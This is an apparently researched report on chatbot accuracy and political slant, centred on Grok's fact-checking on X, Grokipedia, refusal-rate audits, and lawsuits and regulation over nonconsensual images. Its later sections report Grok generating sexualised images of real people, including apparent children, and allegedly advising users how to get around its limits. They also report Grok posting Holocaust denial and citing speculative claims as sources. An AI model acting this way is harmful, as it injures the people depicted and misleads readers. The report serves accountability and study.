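Training RoBERTa on either side's text made it more lenient towards that side's falsehoods, but the overall loss of accuracy has usually been larger on the right. The loss was large for Trump, small for Poilievre and undetectable for opponents of legal psychedelics, so conservative opinions alone are unlikely to be the cause. The quality of the text from which a model learns each side's arguments is a more likely cause, and that quality could differ in another country or period. Progressive adjustments can also produce falsehoods, as they did in Google's image generator.

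The experiments provide direct evidence that partisan training can make a model apply different standards to each side's claims, and that instructions to argue a case can make its answers more misleading or inaccurate. Fine-tuning a modern chatbot towards a party could plausibly also make it state more falsehoods in answer to plain factual questions, but none of these experiments tested that. This is the question that matters most for products such as Arya and Grok.

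## How accurate are these chatbots in everyday use, and do users believe them?

Audits of released chatbots are closer to what users see than controlled experiments are, but any two chatbots differ in much more than their politics. Most of the evidence is about Grok because researchers can collect its public exchanges on X in bulk. Anyone on X can tag Grok's account under a post and ask whether the post is true, and both the question and the answer are public.

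### Grok as a fact-checker on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and to Perplexity's account between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity.

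The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time, significantly more often than either bot agreed with them. Because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, even a perfect bot could not have scored close to 100 per cent. Versions of Grok that the researchers used through xAI's API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at rates not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

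The gap shrank further in a September 2026 revision of the study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts for the new version. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time.

Grok's political stance does not seem to have ruined its fact-checking. The gap between its performance and Perplexity's was about three posts in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, as professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters had done in earlier research. Grok therefore often contradicted the political side that uses it most.

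This doesn't rule out a political effect. Users chose which posts to question, and supporters of both parties more often questioned Republican ones. Grok could also rate more Republican posts false and still be too lenient towards them. Researchers would have to count its errors separately for each party to detect that, and 100 posts are too few.

The better results through the API have two possible explanations. The bot on X has to give a quick public reply in the middle of a thread, which is harder than answering a standalone question. The API versions may have lacked xAI's political instructions, like the business version that the New York Times tested. The data also cover months when xAI repeatedly changed Grok's prompts, and an average over that period could hide a week of very poor results.

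Wack and Warren examined a later period and more posts in a study published in October 2026. They randomly sampled a tenth of the requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the original posts and judged 51.4 per cent of them true. The share varied little by subject, from 49.4 per cent for religion and identity to 58.3 per cent for science and climate.

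No human checked whether these verdicts were right. In a sample reviewed by Perplexity, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones, excluding claims it couldn't resolve. This is weak confirmation, because two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes. Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate, provide better support. Posts that Grok judged false were about four times as likely to carry a displayed note as those it judged true (7.0 per cent against 1.6). Grok can't have copied most of those notes, since only 5.7 per cent of the posts with a displayed note had one before the first request to Grok.

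Readers often can't check Grok's reasoning. Only 30.4 per cent of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### War footage and elections

Grok's record is worse on fast-moving events. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of that conflict in June 2025. One AI-generated video supposedly showing a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv got more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31 per cent of Grok's replies wrongly said that it showed damage at the airport.

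Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and reported words that weren't in the video. Once the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some replies still called the footage real. Grok also treated accurate reports of strikes on Israel, from CNN and other outlets, as evidence that another fake video, of collapsing buildings, was authentic.

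DFRLab used examples to show how Grok fails, but did not estimate an error rate for all 130,000 posts. It also found that Grok was consistent about one rumour, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent: more than 170 replies all stated that the claim could not be verified. Questions about whether an image or video is authentic made up only about 5 per cent of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's sample, but a single fake can reach millions of people during a war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, Grok still sometimes missed manipulated material and at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

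These failures show no sign of a political cause, since recognising a fake airport doesn't depend on political views. Questions about elections are a better place to look for a political effect. In May 2026, Forum AI published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok had the highest rate of the four, at nearly 52 per cent.

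An answer counted as containing an error if even one of its claims was wrong. A chatbot that makes ten claims per answer and gets 5 per cent of them wrong will therefore make an error in about 40 per cent of its answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰). So Grok may have made more mistakes per claim than its rivals, or it may have written longer answers. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that Grok is less accurate than its competitors on a political subject. It doesn't establish the cause, because the four products also search differently and run on different models.

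### Grokipedia

xAI also uses its model to write an encyclopedia. Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had called an extension of "legacy media propaganda". Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, copied nearly all of its 885,279 articles within days of the launch and compared them with Wikipedia's.

Much of Grokipedia is close to Wikipedia. About 56 per cent of its articles carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia, and some others repeat Wikipedia's text word for word, in one case including a grammatical mistake. The articles without the notice differ more from Wikipedia, and they include most of the articles on politics, history and controversial subjects.

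Wikipedia's editors list sources they consider generally unreliable and sources they have blacklisted. Generally unreliable sources made up 5.4 per cent of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9 per cent of Wikipedia's. Among articles without the notice, 11.7 per cent cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each article has more chances to include a bad one, but length can't explain why unreliable sources make up a larger share of its citations.

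Wikipedia editors' lists are arguably not a neutral standard for Grokipedia, which exists to challenge those editors' judgement. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's data. However, the results were much the same with a separate set of ratings that combines several expert assessments of news sites. On those ratings, very low-quality sites made up only 0.03 per cent of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also relied more on academic sources, with 19 academic sites among its hundred most-cited sources, compared with two among Wikipedia's.

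Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia that link to users' conversations with Grok. In one conversation, a user asked for dirt on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and Grok described what it found as "some solid, some speculative". A claim from that reply appeared near the start of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, with the conversation cited as its source.

Bad sources make errors more likely, but Triedman and Mantzarlis did not count errors. A later paper, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), measured political framing instead. It compared biographies of American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using a program that estimates whether a sentence's writer supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89 per cent of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only 53 per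 cent of Democrats' did.

Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies to the left and the most conservative ones' to the right. Once each politician's voting record is taken into account, this no longer looks like a bias towards Republicans. Rightward lean increased with a politician's conservatism about twice as steeply in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Biographies of candidates whose races had received money from Musk's political action committee showed no extra shift. Where Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate", a choice of emphasis that a fact-checker would not mark as an error. The program used to measure lean can't always distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length.

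Grokipedia's problems can spread to other companies' products. Koch and Posztos note that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, and users' proposed corrections have gone unreviewed since about April.

### What happens when chatbots refuse less?

Companies that loosen restrictions expect their chatbots to answer more questions. Chatbots across the industry have begun to do this, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, tested ten leading ones in August 2024 and August 2025 on false claims circulating in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of responses that declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, while the share that repeated the false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent.

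The headline figure mixes two changes. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and repeated the falsehood in 18, so 26 per cent of the answers they actually gave were false. Had they answered everything and made errors at that same rate, the total would have been 26 per cent. The rise therefore splits like this:

35 − 18 = (26 − 18) + (35 − 26) = 8 points from answering more + 9 points from erring more often

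If the higher error rate is applied first instead, answering more prompts accounts for 11 points of the rise and erring more often for 6. In either order, each change accounts for very roughly half of the rise. The calculation assumes that the chatbots would have done as well on the prompts they refused as on those they answered. If they refused mainly the hard ones, answering more would explain a larger part.

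Correct answers became more common too, rising from 51 to 65 per cent. For every hundred prompts, there were 31 fewer refusals, 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. NewsGuard acknowledged in its press release that its broader failure rate, which counts a refusal as a failure, fell from 49 to 35 per cent. Whether users gained depends on how much worse it is to be misled than to get no answer. Most people would probably prefer a refusal to the risk of a false answer about a medical rumour or where to vote.

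Fewer refusals can't explain every chatbot's decline. The Decoder points out that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to give up. A year later it repeated 47 per cent of them, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard blames web search, which most chatbots gained that year. Search exposes them to sites that propagandists create partly to influence AI. This explanation is plausible, but Perplexity was built around search from the start.

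The results also depend heavily on the month chosen, as other audits from the same summer show. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | Did not answer | Debunked it | Falsehoods as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
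| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) provides the July figures. If NewsGuard had published its anniversary comparison a month earlier, it would have reported a two-point rise in false claims and a lower error rate among the answers given. It tests only about ten claims at a time, so one hard claim can change the result. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the figure had fallen to just over 28 per cent by January 2026.

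Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable. According to Euronews (2025), the audit tests ten claims with three prompts each: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the guardrails. With 30 prompts per chatbot, Gemini's rise from 7 to 17 per cent would be a change from two bad responses to five. The malicious prompts also test whether a chatbot will write falsehoods on request, so one with few restrictions could score badly without misinforming anyone who asked a sincere question.

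NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to train models and build guardrails, so it benefits commercially from reports that chatbots spread falsehoods. That is a reason to examine its method, but not to dismiss its figures. In July 2026 NewsGuard repeated the exercise with the broadcaster NPR, this time without the malicious prompts, and NPR's reporters judged the responses themselves. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots, including Grok, debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" responses still gave useful context.

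### What else differs between products

Search can affect a chatbot's accuracy more than any change its developer makes to its politics. In February 2026, researchers at Stanford asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News reports. Grok 4 answered 95.0 per cent correctly, just behind Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, Grok scored highest of the four leading models they tested, at 70 per cent, while GPT-5 fell to 19 per cent.

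Grok flagged 59 per cent of the false details, compared with 80 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but its search often found the right facts anyway. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its responses, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2 per cent, probably because some companies respect the BBC's ban on automated copying and xAI may not. Grok's high score is therefore partly due to its access to the site the questions came from. Across all six chatbots, over 70 per cent of the errors occurred because the model found no relevant page or relied on the wrong one.

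DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) also show the value of good sources in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models, not including Grok, to rate claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search helped only moderately, while summaries of PolitiFact's articles more than tripled the models' average score. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models often only had to find the right summary and copy the answer, though that is roughly what a chatbot with search ought to do when a fact-check exists.

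Comparisons between products must also account for the strength of the underlying models. The weakest performer in Stanford's test was GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. A strong model with a political slant could easily score higher than a weak model without one.

The choice of questions can reverse a ranking. Stanford's questions were about details such as figures and places, which are unlikely to reveal a political slant, while Forum AI's included elections. NewsGuard asks only about false claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score. It would do badly in everyday use, because Grok itself judges about half of the claims people ask it to check to be true. ChatGPT showed this type of failure in an earlier experiment by DeVerna and other colleagues, where it called true headlines true only 15 per cent of the time.

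The date of a test can affect a chatbot's results because the web changes. The British charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false stories before and after publishing articles that debunked them. Grok and one Gemini model later used the articles to correct a mistake about AI-generated pictures of Earth, while two other Gemini models still got it wrong. A chatbot tested a week after its rivals may therefore look more accurate only because new fact-checks were published in the meantime.

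To isolate the effect of Grok's politics, someone would have to run the same model with and without xAI's political instructions, on the same day and with the same search tools and questions. The New York Times did something close to this for political slant, but nobody seems to have done it for accuracy.

An experiment with purpose-built chatbots avoids some of these problems. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from the same model, GPT-5.1. Each was told to reflect its side's principles and could search only that side's outlets, plus fact-checking sites. The left-leaning bot correctly judged 88 to 91 per cent of true headlines and 90 to 91 per cent of false ones. The right-leaning bot correctly judged 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines and 85 to 91 per cent of false ones. The gap could come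 from the instructions or the outlets, and the experiment had no neutral version to show whether taking a side made either bot less accurate. But both were right most of the time, probably because they had to consult professional fact-checkers wherever possible.

### Do users believe the answers?

He and colleagues built their two bots mainly to test whether people would believe them. They recruited 705 Americans, who rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a bot, and rated it again. Participants used both bots in the first study and chose one in the second. The table shows the average change in trust, with the first study's figure before the second's.

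| | Bot's verdict was right | Bot's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True headline | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.96, −1.02 |
| False headline | −0.78, −0.85 | +0.45, +0.27 |

When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the bot was right. People were less swayed when a bot wrongly called a false headline true. Wrong verdicts were uncommon and may have involved headlines that were unusually hard to judge, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. People gave their second rating immediately, so it's unclear how long the effect lasts.

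The bot's politics made little difference, even though the bots' sources were labelled blue or red on the screen. People accepted corrections of false headlines whether or not they thought the bot shared their views. But when a true headline was uncomfortable for the reader's own side, a bot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than a moderate one did.

The reputations of real products seem to matter more. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which bot had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. The bots in the study by He and colleagues had no famous owner and no history, which may be why partisanship affected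 users' reactions to them less. If so, a developer who gives a chatbot a political image makes it less persuasive to some users even when it is right.

People also tend to choose a chatbot that shares their politics. When He and colleagues offered people a choice, 88.8 per cent of liberals took the left-leaning bot and 64.2 per cent of conservatives took the right-leaning one. Moderates also mostly chose the left-leaning bot. This matches the partisan split between users of Grok and Perplexity on X. Errors that favour a bot's political leaning are the most dangerous, because the people who choose that bot are the least likely to look for them.

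*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports the experiment in which ChatGPT rarely recognised true headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not generally help people tell true headlines from false ones, and sometimes made them worse at it. Together with the experiments on political persuasion, this suggests that people respond more reliably to a chatbot's confidence and detail than to its accuracy.

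Any single reply by Grok has limited influence. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first months on X and found that its replies usually reached small audiences and that 76.8 per cent of its users tried it only once. Grok may have a larger effect on other sources of correction. Indicator, a news site, describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's arrival to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. A projection from so short a period can't prove that Grok was the cause. If it was, Grok may be weakening one of its own best sources, since a Community Note made its answers about the fake airport video more accurate.

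## How have governments responded?

Governments have acted on complaints that missing restrictions on chatbots such as Grok let users harm other people, and that the chatbots' answers favour a political side. China regulates both problems in advance. Democracies have more freedom to act on the first, because almost nobody defends a right to make sexual images of children, while companies are generally free to publish political opinions that officials dislike.

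### Early reactions to Grok's posts

On 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, a court in Ankara blocked some of the chatbot's replies in Turkey for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the government would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's abusive comments about Polish politicians. He argued that freedom of speech belongs to humans, not artificial intelligence.

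In November 2025, Grok falsely wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

The French law bans denying a thoroughly documented crime, so an accurate chatbot would never break it. But Turkey's law against insulting the president can punish accurate criticism, so a chatbot might have to become less informative to comply.

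### How did Grok come to make sexual images of real people?

Users had been getting Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. According to a lawsuit by Virginia, xAI gave all users its image generation and editing tools in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). A user could then reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

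Grok often failed to refuse such requests, even when the person in the photo was a child. People also had no reliable way to stop Grok from editing photos they posted. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. X's annual risk reports to the European Union never mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

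In the most widely quoted estimate, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, calculated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Willis (2026) reports in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images* that nearly 30 per cent of the images of children were still visible a week or more after the group identified them.

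The group estimated these totals by classifying a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. Only about 100 images in the sample appeared to show children, so the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The larger total is less affected by sampling error but harder to interpret. It includes people in swimwear, and the group did not examine what users had asked for, so we can't tell from it how many pictures altered a real person's photo without consent. A separate analysis counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January, or about 160,000 a day. The group's average was higher, at about 270,000 a day, but both estimates are very large.

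xAI tightened the restrictions in stages. On 9 January it stopped the @grok account from making images for people who did not pay, though anyone could still use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own app. On 14 January it announced that users of X could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing. By 19 March only paying subscribers could make images on Grok's website and app. Charging for a tool makes its users easier to identify, but it doesn't prevent them from misusing it. In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

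Three countries blocked Grok entirely while these changes were under way.

| Country | Blocked | Restored | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | X wrote to the government describing new measures |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | X announced extra safeguards |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | xAI promised to remove certain tools |

The blocks may have made xAI act sooner, but Britain, California and the European Union were pressing the company in the same weeks, so nobody can isolate the blocks' effect. All three governments that had blocked Grok restored access after receiving assurances. Three days after Malaysia restored access, CBS News reported that Grok could still undress people in photos.

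Grok's restrictions on text were also weak for young users. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok with accounts for teenagers and published its assessment in January 2026. It found that Grok did not verify users' ages or reliably detect signs that a user was a teenager. Grok produced sexual and violent material even in "Kids Mode". Robbie Torney, who led the work, called Grok one of the worst chatbots the organisation had assessed.

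In one test, a tester using a 14-year-old's account complained about an English teacher, and Grok replied that such teachers were trained to manipulate their pupils. Grok was in its "conspiracy" mode, so the reply is weak evidence of how it normally answers, but it strongly suggests that xAI let a child's account use that mode. The usual defence of an irreverent chatbot is that it is joking. An adult might recognise this reply as a joke, but a 14-year-old may not.

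### The American lawsuits

On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general (the chief legal officers of American states and territories) wrote to xAI about nonconsensual, sexually explicit images made with its chatbot, Grok. *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2026) emphasises that both parties took part. According to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* (Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia), they demanded that xAI make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let everyone on X decide whether Grok may edit their content.

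California had already opened an investigation. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over fake sexual images of her. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee also sued the company in March.

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against SpaceX on 23 November over Grok's generation of non-consensual sexual images. In Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Dan Rayfield accuses the company of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place". Virginia's Jay Jones makes a similar accusation. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia claims that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to attract users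 to a product that was lagging behind its rivals. Both states also allege that Grok can still make these images and advises users on how to get around its limits.

Both cases rely on consumer protection law. Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety, failing to disclose known risks and acting unconscionably (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes made*). The cost to xAI would therefore depend heavily on whether the court counts each image, each affected customer or each misleading statement as a violation.

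An advantage of this approach is that the states can focus on what xAI told its customers. The company had promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and a court can compare that promise with what Grok produced. But the states also cite xAI's advertised "spicy mode", and xAI could reply that nobody who saw those advertisements expected a cautious product. Virginia treats Grok's advertised "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew about the danger. That inference is weak because xAI used the phrase in 2023, before Grok could make images.

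xAI's defence is that "bad actors" deliberately broke its rules and worked hard to get past its safeguards, and that it acted promptly to strengthen them. That may be true of the most explicit material. It is a poor explanation for the pictures that began the scandal, because "put her in a bikini" is a plain request that a working safeguard should have refused.

### What has the European Union done?

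The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this before adding Grok, and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The investigation was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the Commission can enforce the law even where the content is plainly illegal.

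In a separate case that has moved further, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan to comply with EU rules. That approval does not appear to cover Grok.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*,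 2026).

The ban may not cover much of what Grok produced. The text that Jarovsky quotes applies to realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of sexually explicit activities, so a fake picture of an adult in a bikini could fall outside it. Canadian legislators faced the same problem in the spring and amended a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Vergnolle doubts that a new law was the best answer when the Commission had not finished enforcing the old one.

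### What does the American order on "woke AI" require?

To address political slant in language models, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 that sets two conditions for the models US federal agencies buy. The order, called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", cites as one of its reasons a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders, an evident reference to Google's image generator.

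The first condition, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. DeepSeek's stock replies about Taiwan and Google's pictures of the founders would both fail this test.

The second principle is ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A supplier could therefore sell a conservative or progressive model and argue that it complied, provided it disclosed the stance.

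The ban on slant also covers only what a supplier does "intentionally". A supplier whose model leans left by accident seems to comply with the ban, but may still fail the broader requirement that the tool be neutral.

The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies three months to update their buying rules. At a minimum, suppliers must provide:

- a policy on acceptable use
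- a document describing the model, such as a model card
- instructions for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

Agencies that need more detail can ask about training, system prompts, filters, tests for bias, and any changes other companies made, but the guidance discourages them from demanding model weights. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the supplier may have to pay for removing the system.

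The guidance does not set a minimum score for neutrality. This is sensible in one respect, because the same model can look moderate or strongly slanted depending on the test. But each agency must then decide what counts as a violation, and a supplier can satisfy most of the requirements with paperwork.

### How has the government applied it?

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause based on the order. The draft went well beyond political neutrality, because it would also have prevented a supplier's AI from refusing lawful government requests because of the supplier's own policies. Suppliers objected, and the agency extended the comment period.

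In a new AI strategy in January, the Pentagon rejected models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and told officials to seek contracts that allowed any lawful use. A dispute with Anthropic followed because the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" and told agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

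That dispute was about permitted uses, and the government did not rely on evidence that Claude's answers were slanted. It still matters for the order because it shows how easily officials can call a restriction "woke" when it has nothing to do with a model's political opinions.

### Grok as a government supplier

The US government has continued to buy Grok during these controversies. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September, the General Services Administration agreed to a deal offering federal agencies 18 months of Grok for 42 cents per agency. On 12 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks, in the same week that Malaysia and the Philippines blocked it.

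A coalition of advocacy groups including Public Citizen asked the budget office in August 2025 to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that it broke the president's order. Some of the evidence supports them, because xAI appears to have made an intentional ideological judgement. The New York Times found that the company's instructions had moved many of Grok's answers to the right, and Musk had publicly promised to change particular answers.

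xAI has two good replies. It publishes many of its prompts, so a user can arguably find out about the judgements in them, which the order permits. And federal employees may be using something closer to the business version, whose answers the Times found much more neutral. The first reply is weaker because the published prompts have not always been complete. An agency could settle the matter by testing the exact version it buys and demanding every instruction that comes with it, which the guidance allows it to do.

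### Can a government set rules for a chatbot's opinions?

American courts would probably strike down a general law requiring chatbots to be politically neutral. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. That case was about social media feeds, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as its developer's speech. But writing a system prompt for how a model should discuss abortion looks much like making an editorial decision.

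Officials can also put pressure on companies without a new law. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested the companies might have deceived consumers. Virginia and Oregon rely on the same kind of consumer protection law against xAI, but they can compare a promise about safety with images that Grok made. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so no fact could show that the chatbots had misled anyone.

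Defenders of Trump's order reply that it does not regulate private products. They argue that the government, like any customer, may decide what a tool it pays for should do, and that the order itself advises caution about regulating models in the private market. The Supreme Court has accepted that the government may choose which messages its own programmes convey, but it held in a 2013 case about funding for AIDS charities that the government may not use its money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

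The order is fairly safe legally if suppliers can comply with a separate federal version of their models. Its legality is more doubtful if they have to retrain the model that everyone uses, or if officials punish a company for what its public chatbot says. Companies can easily create a separate version with a system prompt, but that can't remove every political leaning that comes from training. A company that depends on federal sales might decide that changing its main model is safer than maintaining two.

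Another objection is that the neutrality rule is itself slanted. The only dogma the order names is DEI, which it defines to include concepts that social scientists study and debate, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A cautious supplier might train its model to avoid these subjects, or to express more doubt about them than the evidence warrants, while leaving errors that favor conservative views uncorrected. This would make the model less truthful and so breach the order's first condition.

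The order's wording offers some protection, since a model may discuss these ideas when a user asks about them, and the ban on partisan judgements covers both sides. But suppliers have to guess how officials will apply it. The administration that wrote the order has called a company "woke" over limits on surveillance and weapons, and has kept buying a chatbot whose owner openly promised to change its political answers. A supplier judging by those decisions would worry much more about its model leaning left than leaning right.

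## Can a developer loosen restrictions or correct a slant without these failures?

At least one small model has become more willing to discuss politics and more even-handed about it. In May 2026, Phan and colleagues, mostly from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published a method they call political consistency training. It aims to make a model treat both sides alike, whatever its own opinions.

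### How does consistency training work?

The method builds on a test with 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on the left and the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. The researchers make the same request about both members of a pair, changing only the subject. For example, they ask for an argument that socialism is good and another that capitalism is good. Combining the 50 pairs with five wordings and four verdicts (good, bad, right and wrong) produces 1,000 pairs of requests.

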